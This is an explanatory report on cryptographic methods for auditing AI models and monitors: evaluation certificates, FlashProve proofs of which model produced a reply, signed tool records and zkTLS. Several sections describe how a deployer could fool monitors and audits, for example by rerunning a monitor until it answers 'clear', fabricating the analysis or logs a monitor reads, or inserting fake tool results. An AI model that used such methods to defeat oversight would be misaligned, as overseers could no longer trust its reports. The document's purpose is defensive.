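Even a deployer that serves the certified model may be serving a bad one. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could fit a model to the chosen benchmark and then pass every check. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that a model can be certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data but score under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution.

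The audit data are the test cases the certificate is based on. The distribution is the source of those cases, including how often each kind comes up. For the insurer, the distribution might be all the claims customers file in a typical year.

Most of the experiments used decision trees, which sort cases through simple comparisons. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the gap was smaller, with average accuracies of 89% on the audit data and 70% on other data in one test. Two standard statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data did not expose the models, and a proof of correct training does not help either. In some experiments the deployer needed to know only a small part of the audit data.

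None of this involves a flaw in the proof system. Write h for the model, S for the audit data, n for the number of cases in S, and D for the distribution. There are two error rates:

measured error = (cases in S that h gets wrong) / n

true error = probability that h gets a new case from D wrong

The usual certificate proves that the model's measured error on the test set S is below some limit t. A regulator wants to know the true error, because next year's customers will file claims that are not in S. S is part of the proven statement, so the deployer cannot lie about its score on S, but the proof does not constrain how the model treats any other case. Luck and colleagues therefore say that the earlier schemes are not technically incorrect but never gave the guarantee auditors need.

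They propose a security definition that refers to D directly. A deployer whose model has the desired property on D should pass the audit, except with a small probability. The commitment should be binding and the proof zero-knowledge, as usual. Finally, if the committed model clearly lacks the property on D, the deployer should fail with high probability, whatever it does. (The "clearly" is there because a finite test cannot tell a true error of 5% from one of 5.01%. Luck and colleagues handle this by allowing the guarantee to be slightly looser than the target.)

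### Commit, sample, prove

The repair is mostly a change in the order of events. In the weak arrangement, the deployer sees the audit data before it commits to a model. The template that Luck and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. The deployer commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n cases from D and sends them to the deployer.
3. The deployer proves that the committed model passes the agreed check on those cases.

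As in spot checks on a log, the insurer commits to the model before it sees the test claims, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them.

The test data must be independent of the model for the test score to be a reliable estimate of its true error. Suppose a fixed model has a true error of 20%. It has a 20% chance of getting each fresh case wrong, so its error rate over a thousand cases will almost certainly be close to 20%. This reasoning fails if the deployer picked the model after seeing the cases, because the deployer could already know which ones the model would get wrong.

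The same goes for the training data. If it includes the audit cases, the score partly measures memory, which can happen without bad faith when a test set is on the public internet. Independence still lets the deployer train on any data it likes, or even set the weights by hand, because a fresh sample measures whatever model results.

Luck and colleagues prove that the order of steps is enough. In their theorem, a deployer with a clearly bad model passes with probability at most about κ + p, where κ is the chance of fooling the proof system, which is negligible in a good one, and p is the chance that a bad model gets a lucky sample.

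The hard part of the argument is ruling out a deployer that commits once and then uses a different model for each sample. This relies on the extractor that knowledge soundness guarantees, which recovers a model, reruns the deployer with a new sample, and recovers a model again. If the two models differ, the deployer has opened one commitment in two ways, which the commitment's binding property makes infeasible. If they are the same, the deployer had settled on the model before seeing either sample, and ordinary statistics apply.

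### How many fresh cases an auditor needs

The chance of a lucky sample depends on its size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, bounds the probability that the measured error misses the true error by δ or more:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

Suppose the auditor wants to know the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. Then δ is 0.05 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.01. Solving for n gives

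n ≥ ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²) = 5.298 / 0.005 ≈ 1,060

So about 1,060 fresh cases are enough, regardless of the model's size or how many customers it serves, provided the auditor draws them after the deployer has committed to the model. Questions the deployer saw before committing would not support this bound, even if there were a million of them.

However, a pass guarantees less than the 5-point margin suggests. The auditor wants a true error of at most t, but an honest deployer whose model has a true error of exactly t would fail about half the time if the pass mark were also t. Luck and colleagues therefore accept a measured error of up to t + δ. A passing model's measured error could itself be up to δ below its true error, so the certificate guarantees only a true error of at most t + 2δ. With a target of 90% accuracy and a δ of 5 points, the pass mark is 85% and the certificate guarantees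 only 80%.

| Margin δ | Fresh cases at 99% confidence | Accuracy guaranteed if the target is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,060 | 80% |
| 2.5 points | 4,239 | 85% |
| 1 point | 26,492 | 88% |

Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and the deployer has to prove the model's output on each one. At the speeds South and colleagues measured in 2024, proving 1,060 outputs takes about 55 minutes for the small image classifier. For the small language model, it would take 34 days on one machine, even if every answer were a single token.

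Certifying fairness takes more test data. Demographic parity, a common measure, compares how often a model approves people from two groups. Each group has its own sampling error, so Luck and colleagues can only guarantee a gap of at most t + 4δ, where t is the target gap and δ is the sampling error allowed for each group. To guarantee with 99% confidence that the gap exceeds the target by no more than 5 percentage points, the auditor needs 19,173 people from each group. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct decision for each person, because the measure only counts approvals.

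The 1% risk of error applies to each attempt. If a deployer can hide failures and keep submitting bad models, each tested on a new sample, the bound allows a 63% chance that at least one passes in 100 attempts. A relying party should therefore ask how many models the deployer submitted. A deployer with 100 candidates could commit to all of them before the auditor tests them on a single sample. By the same inequality, 1,981 cases would be enough to keep the overall risk at 1%.

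### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published auditing schemes and found six of them at least partly vulnerable.

Three schemes are vulnerable as designed, because the deployer supplies the data. Confidential-PROFITT, which certifies that decision trees are fair, assumes that the deployer honestly commits to its real training data. In P2NIA, the deployer sends the auditor a synthetic dataset along with the model's predictions, and no proof connects the predictions to a model. In Confidential-DPproof, the deployer picks the training data. The scheme certifies that the deployer trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person.

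The next three schemes certify accuracy: a decision-tree scheme by Zhang and colleagues, zkCNN for image models, and ezDPS for a pipeline of older machine-learning methods. Their descriptions don't specify when the deployer sees the test data, but all three mention the option of using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. Luck and colleagues say each could serve as the proof system in their template, so fixing the vulnerability would not require new cryptography.

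The remaining three schemes hold up. Kang and colleagues' 2022 scheme puts the steps in the right order. The deployer commits to the model, the client commits to a test set, both put down a deposit, and only then does the client reveal the test set. FairProof uses no test set and instead gives each customer a certificate about their own case, so it provides no evidence before deployment. OATH checks fairness on the queries that customers actually send. All three schemes certify only the cases they examine, and nobody has yet derived the kind of bound for them that Hoeffding's inequality gives.

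Luck and colleagues picked the nine as illustrations, so six out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field. Three of the six also depend on how somebody sets up the audit. Still, the review does not look like an attempt to discredit rivals, since Papernot co-wrote it as well as Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof.

Commit-sample-prove does not help with Confidential-DPproof, because the claim being proved is about how training treated people's data, and there is no test set for an auditor to draw. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record and requiring the deployer to prove that every training record carries a different person's signature. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop every form of cheating.

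More recent designs still tend to certify a fixed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers language models, makes the evaluation sequences part of the public statement, so a valid proof concerns the score on those sequences. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) aims to certify generalization, meaning how well a model performs on new data, but relative to a training set that the deployer commits to. It explicitly excludes deployers that forge this set, and relies on trusted sources or additional proofs to show that the data are authentic.

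*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking that banks lend fairly, comes closer to the fix. The bank commits to its validation data, and a random value from the examiner selects which rows are used in the test. The bank can't choose the sample, but it does choose the data the sample comes from, and that data may not resemble real applicants. The current implementation also lacks a separate commitment to the model's weights, so a valid proof shows only that some set of weights consistent with the examiner's verification key produced the statistic.

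### Where the fresh cases come from

With this repair, the auditor needs a source of cases that the deployer has not seen, that resemble real use, and that come with correct answers. For the insurer, that means 1,060 claims and a reliable judgement on whether each one deserved payment. The insurer has the most realistic claims, but if the auditor asks it for last year's files, the deployer is supplying the data again and can leave out awkward claims before the auditor draws a sample. Claims from a rival insurer or a public body would be safer, though their customers may differ from the insurer's.

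Each audit also uses up test cases, because the deployer sees them and the auditor cannot use them again for the next model. Luck and colleagues mention three ways to deal with this, without choosing one: gather new data regularly, hide the test data from the deployer during the audit, or audit continuously on users' own queries. Hiding the data could involve secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, or trusted hardware that holds both the model and the test set.

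Users' own queries resemble real use better than any collection an auditor could assemble. OATH audits the model on these queries, but it assumes that the deployer and its customers do not collude. A deployer that could pass off its own accounts as customers could fill the audit with easy queries. An audit on live queries may also have to wait a long time for the correct answers. A lender learns whether a loan was sound only when the borrower repays or defaults, so an accuracy audit on live loans could lag years behind the model.

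The model's inputs may also drift away from D after an honest audit. Suppose the insurer's model is right on 90% of claims from D, and a year later 20% of claims are of a kind that was rare before, such as those from a new line of travel insurance. If the model gets all of those wrong and stays 90% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy falls to 72%. The commitment still matches, every challenge succeeds, and the certificate is still true of last year's claims.

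An auditor can catch this by testing a new sample of current claims against the same commitment. Monthly checks at a margin of 5 points would take 12,720 claims with known correct answers each year. Some deployers retrain their models every week to keep up with drift. If the insurer does the same, each version needs its own commitment and fresh sample, and the yearly total rises to about 55,000 at the same margin.

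## FlashProve: proving which model produced a reply

Customers can challenge a company's replies only if proving them is practical for the company. FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released on 2 November 2026. It takes about a minute to prove one token from a model with 400 billion parameters. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes for a tiny model.

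Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a user who cannot tell which model wrote a reply. A routing service may have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker may have changed the text. Monitoring has the same problem because many monitors use a language model to read what an agent did, and Mnemom does not prove that stage. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the uses Anthropic suggests include letting a company prove that a particular model carried out a safety analysis.

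### Commitment, proof and check

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then answers requests as they arrive and proves afterwards that the committed model produced the replies. The statement it proves has the same form as in an evaluation certificate, with a prompt as the input and a reply as the output.

Write W again for the weights, x for the prompt and y_1, y_2, … for the tokens of the reply. At each position the model gives every possible next token a score. For each position i that the proof covers, it establishes that

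y_i = the token that scores highest under W, given x and y_1, …, y_(i−1)

A model has to generate a reply one token at a time. The prover starts with the finished reply, so it can process all positions in one pass, the way a model processes a prompt.

FlashProve uses hash functions to turn an interactive oracle proof into a cryptographic one (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). In an interactive oracle proof, the prover fixes long tables of values from the computation, encoded so that any error spreads to many entries, and the verifier checks a few entries at random. Hash functions fix the tables, as in a Merkle tree, and generate the random choices, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. A prover could retry in private, as with the spot checks on logs, but proof systems give each attempt so little chance of success that retrying is hopeless. Anthropic also expects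 the design to withstand quantum computers.

| | Provider | Relying party |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Weights, prompt and reply | Commitment (a 6.5 MB download), prompt, reply and proof |
| Hardware | One GPU with 80 GB of memory, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of main memory | An ordinary processor |
| Needs from someone else | Nothing | Confirmation that the commitment belongs to the promised model |

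The confirmation in the last row matters because a provider could commit to a cheap model, advertise it under an expensive model's name, and still produce proofs that verify. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, advises customers to get the commitment's identifier from a trusted party that vouches for the model. An evaluator who has tested the model against that commitment could fill this role.

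### Tests on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta whose weights are public. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. About 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active at a time, and the prover's work grows with the number of active parameters. The prover also loads the weights from main memory one layer at a time, so one GPU is enough.

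On one H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second when it proves 24 requests together, which takes 221 to 226 seconds. It proves a single request at only 17 tokens a second, so a full request of 1,024 tokens takes 59 seconds. In either case the proof arrives well after the reply. A monitor could still block an action immediately, but the proof of its verdict would come later.

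The figure of 110 tokens a second includes the tokens in the prompt. In the main benchmark, the prover processed up to 1,024 tokens per request and proved only one generated token. Ticong reports that the researchers also tried checking every token of the reply and measured no difference in speed.

Each proof is about 19 MB. Verifying one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so someone with many proofs can check them faster by giving each thread its own proof. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and the provider has to do it again after about 16 million requests. Anyone relying on the proofs would presumably then need the new commitment and confirmation that it belongs to the same weights.

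Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes to process the same text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* puts the ratio at 72 across runs and 94 under the heaviest load. The baseline is prompt processing, which usually needs less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that mostly writes.

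Anthropic made these measurements itself, but the code is public and anyone with the hardware can repeat them. The comparison with VerInf, an earlier system, also comes from Anthropic. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, which is about 900 times as long per token as FlashProve takes on a single request and 5,700 times as long as in batches. Some of that difference may come from hardware.

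Attestable, a start-up, is a closer rival. It reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its own benchmarks alpha results. Several groups are narrowing the speed gap between proving and serving. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary published by FAR.AI, describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on two years of such progress, which makes real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

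### Cheaper checks with a weaker guarantee

A provider can avoid most of the computation needed for a proof if the relying party accepts some chance of missing a fraud. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the intermediate values of the model's computation and then opens a few of them at random. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds for models such as Llama-2-7B.

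If the provider swapped the whole model, most of the intermediate values would probably be wrong, so opening a few should expose the swap. A small change at one step is more likely to escape detection. That risk may be acceptable to a customer who checks many replies and can cancel a large contract. A full proof is better suited to a single high-stakes verdict because it leaves the provider only a negligible chance of cheating.

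*Maverick* (2026), a scheme that shares its name with Meta's model, moves the work to the customer. The customer's computer evaluates part of the model and checks the server's matrix multiplications, while the server only runs ordinary inference. In the Llama 4 tests, the customer's side needed at most 7 GB of memory. The customer has to take part while the model is replying, so the scheme seems poorly suited to a regulator who arrives months later. It also gives the customer part of the model, which a company with secret weights may not accept.

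### Why ordinary replies fail the check

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. According to its repository, the code is an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

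The biggest obstacle to using FlashProve on live traffic is that it proves the output of a slightly different model from the one providers normally serve. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so FlashProve uses an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick. GPUs normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so its results can vary slightly with the order of operations. FlashProve also requires deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas ordinary services often pick tokens partly at random.

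The researchers took 192 stored replies from conventional floating-point inference and compared them with the integer model's choices. None of the 192 matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position. (They only scored these replies and did not run the full cryptographic check.)

This doesn't mean that the two versions behave very differently. Suppose the floating-point model scores "refund" at 0.412 and "payment" at 0.411 for the next word. A rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse the order, although both words may be fine. Such near-ties come up repeatedly in a long reply. If the two versions agree on a share p of positions, and the disagreements are independent, a reply of L tokens matches completely with probability

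p^L

With 99% agreement and 500 tokens, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Only about one reply in 192 would be expected to match.

An honest provider that serves the model in the ordinary way would therefore fail nearly every exact check, just as a provider that swapped the model would. Ticong likewise notes that a mismatch does not establish that the provider substituted anything.

One remedy is FlashProve's alternative scoring policy, which lets a reply deviate from the highest-scoring tokens within configured limits. But a cheaper model will often choose tokens that the expensive model also scores highly, so generous limits could let a substitute pass. Ticong notes that acceptance under this policy does not establish how the text was generated.

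The stricter remedy is to serve exactly the computation that the proof covers. A provider could serve the integer model and give up random sampling. In principle, it could keep sampling by fixing the random numbers in advance and proving that step too, though FlashProve doesn't offer this. *Sable* (2026) aims for bit-exact proofs, in which the proved computation matches the served one in every digit, and measures its overhead against its own serving engine. It proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, in about 92 seconds on one workstation GPU, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. It has no zero-knowledge mode yet, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

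### The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code

Even a sound proof system can fail if the software that checks the proofs has a bug, like the one Code4rena reported in SP1's verifiers. Anthropic's team tried to reduce this risk with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They used it to state and prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and that honest proofs pass.

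FlashProve has two verifiers. The team has proved that the slow one, written in Lean, accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The C++ verifier, meant for daily use, has no such guarantee. Their agreement on every test proof is reassuring about honest proofs and the forgeries the team tried, but an attacker would look for a malformed proof that only the C++ verifier accepts. For an important case, a relying party could rerun the check with the Lean verifier.

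Help Net Security describes three versions of the system: the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. The team does not promise that all three agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper's claims, and the repository includes an interactive visualizer to help.

Better software cannot fully replace that reading. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that a computer can check a proof of a formal statement but cannot check whether the statement expresses what its writer meant. If someone mistakenly left the reply out of the statement, the computer would still confirm the theorem, even though it would not cover replies. Succinct adds that for a full cryptographic protocol, people may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean.

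None of the prover has been formally checked, but this matters less to a relying party because a faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. It may produce proofs that fail, and it may leak the weights, which would hurt the provider.

Testing with deliberate forgeries is another way to find errors. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up preprint aimed at commercial services, reports that its verifier rejected all 256 small changes to a valid witness, as well as proofs with deleted constraints or a swapped reply. These tests used a reference circuit with only 64 rows. The verification time of 10 milliseconds was also measured on that circuit, so it is weak evidence of how long a proof for a 400-billion-parameter model would take to check.

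### The cost of proving a monitor

The mismatch problem is less serious for a monitor, because a company can run the integer version of a model as its monitor from the start and never has to reconcile its output with a floating-point original. The company should also measure the monitor's accuracy on the integer version.

FlashProve's throughput implies a much lower price than the $1,000 or more that Garden estimated for proving a language model's output. At 111 tokens a second, a request of 1,024 tokens takes 9.2 seconds of GPU time. The table below applies this rate to the invented month of 10,000 actions, with one monitoring request per action, using an illustrative H100 rental price of $3 an hour.

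| | One request | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time, in batches of 24 | 9.2 seconds | 26 hours |
| Rental cost, in batches | $0.008 | $77 |
| GPU time, one at a time | 59 seconds | 163 hours |
| Rental cost, one at a time | $0.05 | $490 |
| Size of the proofs | 19 MB | 188 GB |
| Checking time on one thread | 21 seconds | 58 hours |

The conclusion hardly depends on the rental price. A batched proof would cost $1,000 only if the GPU rented for about $390,000 an hour. Even VerInf's 14.3 hours would cost only $43 at the assumed price if it ran on one such GPU. Garden may refer to longer texts or slower systems, but at least for short texts, cost is no longer a strong reason to leave a monitor's language-model stage unproved.

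Length is the more serious constraint. The monitor's instructions, the agent's rules, the reasoning trace and the monitor's answer must all fit into 1,024 tokens. A long trace would have to be split, and the monitor could then miss a violation that is visible only across several pieces, such as an agent reading a customer's address in one step and emailing it to a stranger much later. *Sable* already handles 16 times as many tokens, so this limit may not last.

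FlashProve also has a privacy problem, because the relying party needs the monitor's prompt to check a proof, and that prompt includes the agent's trace. The deployer may be unable to share a trace about private matters, such as a customer's medical bills. Another circuit could check the proof while keeping the trace secret, as South and colleagues proposed for test answers, but somebody would have to build one for proofs of this size. If the monitor's weights are public, a relying party that is allowed to see the trace can also rerun the monitor on its own GPUs and doesn't need a proof.

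### Choosing what to prove

Deterministic decoding is awkward for a chatbot but useful for a monitor, because each input has exactly one provable answer. With random sampling, a deployer could run the monitor on a worrying trace ten times and keep a run that ended in "clear". FlashProve's looser scoring policy would bring back some of this freedom, because the deployer could choose between "clear" and "violation" whenever both fall within the permitted limits.

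The deployer could also reword the monitor's instructions slightly until the answer changes, so both sides should fix the exact wording in advance and let only the trace vary.

The relying party also has to check which tokens a proof covers. Suppose a monitor writes a short analysis and ends with a verdict, and the proof covers only the verdict. The deployer could replace the analysis with "The agent asked for permission first, so this is harmless." Given that text, the committed model would output "clear" as its verdict, and the proof would verify. Proving every token of the monitor's answer prevents this, and in Anthropic's tests it took no measurable extra time.

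None of these precautions ensures that the monitor works well. A deployer could train a model that answers "clear" to everything, commit to it, and prove that it produced each verdict. An auditor can expose such a monitor by testing it on fresh traces after the deployer has committed to it, the same order used for evaluation certificates. A monitor that passes may still be fooled by an agent whose reasoning looks harmless.

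Another gap is that a provider could use the committed model for requests it expects to prove and a cheaper one for the rest. Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of prompt processing, so few providers will prove every reply, but random challenges are practical. The 299 challenges from the insurance example would take about 46 minutes to prove in batches on one H100, even if every request were full-length. The provider must commit to its replies before it learns which ones will be challenged. It must also use the integer model for every reply, or its honest replies will fail too.

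The deployer can also fake the text that the monitor reads. If it gives a committed monitor a log of made-up harmless emails, the monitor will correctly find nothing wrong, and every proof will verify.

Proving the agent's replies as well would make the fabrication harder, because the deployer could no longer write the agent's reasoning by hand. But the deployer could still give the agent's model a harmless task, save its reasoning, and present it as a record of the real work. The proof would show a relying party that the committed model produced the text, but not whether the agent did the task for a customer or the deployer made it up for the audit.

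## Taking observations from a source that signs them

FlashProve ties a reply to a model, but the deployer still supplies the text that the model reads. Some of an agent's actions also leave records with outside organisations, such as a bank, a code host or a laboratory. If the organisation signs its records, the deployer cannot alter them or invent new ones without the organisation's key.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) worked out how much difference the signature makes for computations whose result depends on an outside source, which cryptographers call an oracle. In one of their examples, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know whether this is correct but has no right to see the records, and checking it takes a physician's judgement. In another, a company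 claims that its secret drug candidate passes some laboratory tests, and a prospective partner wants evidence.

The source is a function f that returns the answer a = f(q) to a query q. The agreed check D takes a public conclusion x and confidential data w as inputs, and can query the source. The prover claims that there is a w for which D accepts x and w, given the answers of f.

### Two theorems

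Without signatures, there is an impossibility theorem:

In the random oracle model, there is an oracle-aided computation that has no witness-hiding argument, even if checking the argument may take much longer than the computation itself.

The random oracle model treats the source's answers as random values that never change once drawn. Witness hiding is a weaker form of privacy than zero knowledge. The relying party may learn something about w, but not enough to recover it or find other data that would pass the same check. Because witness hiding is impossible for the computation in question, zero knowledge is impossible too.

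With signatures, the answer is reversed:

> If collision-resistant hash functions exist, then for every source f, every computation that uses f has a zero-knowledge argument that uses the signed version of f. The prover is efficient, and checking the argument is much faster than running the computation.

Collision resistance makes a hash commitment binding. The formal version of the theorem requires it to hold even against someone who can query the signing source.

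### Molecules and tests

To prove the impossibility theorem, Chiesa and colleagues use a table with a column for each of m laboratory tests and a row for each of 2^m possible molecules. Each cell is independently "pass" or "fail" with equal probability. The public claim is that some molecule passes every test, and the secret is which one. Anyone who wants a test result has to tell the laboratory the molecule's structure.

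A given molecule passes all m tests with probability 2^−m, so with a hundred tests nobody could find a winner by trial and error. The chance that the table contains no winner is (1 − 2^−m)^(2^m), or about 37%.

Suppose there is no winner. A cheating prover picks a random molecule w and runs the honest prover's program on it. When the program queries the laboratory about w, the cheating prover answers "pass" itself. For all other queries, it relays the laboratory's real answers.

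The contrasting case is a world in which w really does pass every test. An honest prover there runs the same program with the same answers, so it sends the relying party the same messages. The relying party should accept in this world and reject in the other. It can tell them apart only by the laboratory's results for w, so it has to ask the laboratory about w. To do that it must know w, which it can only have learned from the prover.

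The formal result is an inequality. Let α be the chance that an honest prover fails to convince, β the chance that a cheating prover succeeds, and ε the chance that someone with the relying party's view of the exchange can recover a winning molecule. For large m,

α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 2^−m)^(2^m) > 0.36

If α and β are both 1%, the exchange gives away a winning molecule at least 34% of the time.

The theorem limits only what can be checked privately. A partner who is allowed to see the molecule can commission the m tests itself and be certain of the answer, and a regulator with the right to see a deployer's payments can ask the bank. Private checks of many particular claims may also still be possible, since the theorem shows only that no method works for all claims, and test results for real molecules are not independent coin flips.

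Chiesa and colleagues extend the impossibility result to debate, in which a second AI system that does not know the secret attacks the first one's claim. If the honest attacker is efficient, the relying party could run it on its own computer, which reduces the debate to an exchange with a single prover.

### What the signature changes

In the molecule example, the relying party has to question the laboratory because it has no other way to tell whether an answer is genuine. A signed source instead returns

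(a, σ), where a = f(q) and σ is a signature on the pair (q, a)

Anyone with the laboratory's public key can check the signature σ without contacting the laboratory. The signature must cover the question as well as the answer, or the company could attach a signed "pass" for aspirin to its own molecule. Similarly, a bank's signature on the words "no payments" proves little unless it also covers the account and the month.

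The prover runs D, keeps a record of every question, answer and signature, and proves this statement:

> I know confidential data and a record such that the check accepts with the answers in the record, and every signature in the record is valid.

Checking this statement does not require querying the source, so an ordinary zero-knowledge proof can cover it. The relying party needs only the source's public key and sees neither the questions nor the answers. In the paper's construction, a cheater could pass a single session about three times in four, so the two sides repeat it 128 times, which reduces the chance of cheating successfully to about 1 in 10^16. Chiesa and colleagues kept the construction simple to show that such a proof is possible, and they expect modern proof systems to make it efficient.

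If a prover convinces the relying party of a false claim, its record must contain a wrong answer with a valid signature. An honest source would not have signed that answer, so the prover must have forged the signature, which is infeasible. This reasoning fails if the source signs wrong answers. Chiesa and colleagues note that their program ensures that the record "is signed, not that its answers agree with f".

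The signer also sees every question, including the secret molecule, and has to keep them confidential. This matters little for bank records, because a bank already knows about its customers' payments.

### Whose key signs the record

The signed version of the theorem replaces trust in the prover with trust in the signer, who must sign only genuine answers and guard the key. A deployer that signs its own log is both prover and signer, so it could sign a month of invented, harmless emails and prove that they contain no violations. The relying party would learn only that someone with the deployer's key had signed the log. This is no reason to believe the log, though it may help in a later dispute because the deployer could not easily disown what it signed.

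A signature on the deployer's side can still help catch a model's false claims about its tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system where the agent's runtime, the software that carries out tool calls, signs a receipt for each call. The language model has no access to the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a mailbox search that never happened. But whoever runs the runtime can sign anything. The receipts also use HMAC, which signs and checks with the same secret key, so an outsider who could check a receipt could also forge one.

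*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes giving the signing key to the service that the agent calls. Under the paper's protocol, called Sello, a bank that receives a request from an agent would sign a receipt containing the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and reply. The bank would then encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public tamper-evident log. It would get the owner's encryption key from the agent's access token. The token's issuer has signed that key, so the company operating the agent cannot substitute its own.

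Sello is designed for an owner who does not trust the company that operates the agent. If the deployer is also the owner, it holds the decryption key, and a regulator can read only the unencrypted part of each receipt, which includes the name of the service that signed it and a hash of the access token. The regulator could therefore count the receipts for any token it knows about. Like the mail gateway's count in the invented example, this could reveal missing entries, unless the deployer used a token the regulator doesn't know about.

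Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Someone who steals a service's key could also backdate receipts to before the theft. Sello therefore uses the time recorded in the public log, which the thief does not control, to decide whether the key was still valid.

How much assurance a signature adds also depends on what the signer could gain or lose by signing false data. A bank that falsified a customer's statement would risk its licence, but a small supplier that earns most of its income from the deployer may sign whatever the deployer wants.

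### Proving what a web server sent

Few banks sign their web pages in a form that a customer could show to somebody else. TLS, the protocol behind https, does not provide such a signature. The server proves its identity with a certificate when the connection opens, but both ends then protect their messages with shared secret keys. The customer could use those keys to fabricate a reply from the bank, so a saved copy of the session doesn't prove to a third party what the bank sent.

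Methods often called zkTLS solve this by adding a notary. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, call the results Web Proofs and describe a version that works as follows:

1. The deployer opens a connection to the bank's website. The deployer and the notary each hold part of the secret for the deployer's end, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. They compute the messages together, using secure multi-party computation. Only the deployer sees the text, and the bank needs no new software.
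3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The deployer shows the relying party selected parts of the exchange, such as a list of payments, without showing others, such as its password.
5. The relying party checks these parts against the notary's signature and the bank's public key.

Grigor and colleagues developed their system for agents that run on other people's machines, and cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In their tests, the overhead of calling a language model this way was typically less than three times that of a direct call. For a deployer that rents its model from a provider, this is a lower-overhead alternative to FlashProve, but it proves less. A Web Proof shows that the provider's server sent the reply, so the relying party still has to trust the provider to run the advertised model.

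The notary, not the bank, provides the signature. A deployer that ran its own notary would hold both parts of the secret and could forge any bank statement. Grigor and colleagues assume that the notary follows the protocol. They suggest giving the role to an independent organisation, splitting it among several, or running the notary in trusted hardware.

Even with an honest notary, a Web Proof shows only that the server sent certain text, and many servers send back whatever their users typed in. For example, a code host can record when it receives a change to a program, but the date inside the change comes from the author's computer. A deployer could backdate a change, upload it, and get a valid proof that the code host displays the false date.

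| Who signs | What a valid signature shows | Who could produce a false record |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Someone with the deployer's key signed the log | The deployer |
| The agent's runtime | The language model did not make up the tool call | Whoever runs the runtime |
| The service that the agent called | The service vouches for the request and its reply | The service, perhaps at the deployer's request |
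| A notary in a web session | The server sent this text | The server, or the notary and the deployer together |

### Tool results inside an agent's proof

An agent's model calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next action. In a proof of the model's run, the tool's result is just more input text. A deployer could therefore insert a fake message that a manager had approved a transfer, and the genuine model might then send the money.

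To prevent this, *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) binds each tool result to a smaller proof of where it came from. If the tool is a web service, this can be a zkTLS proof. If the prover can run the tool's code itself, it can be a proof from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, the kind of system Mnemom uses for its verdict rules. The complete proof covers the model's run and all the smaller proofs, so the deployer cannot swap in a different tool result between steps.

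Like FlashProve, zkAgent proves a finished transcript in one pass rather than token by token. Wang and colleagues tested it on a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019.

| | zkAgent | zkGPT, an earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per token | 0.40 seconds | About 5 minutes |
| Proving time for 512 tokens | About 3.4 minutes | About 44 hours |
| Verification time | 0.42 seconds | 73 minutes |

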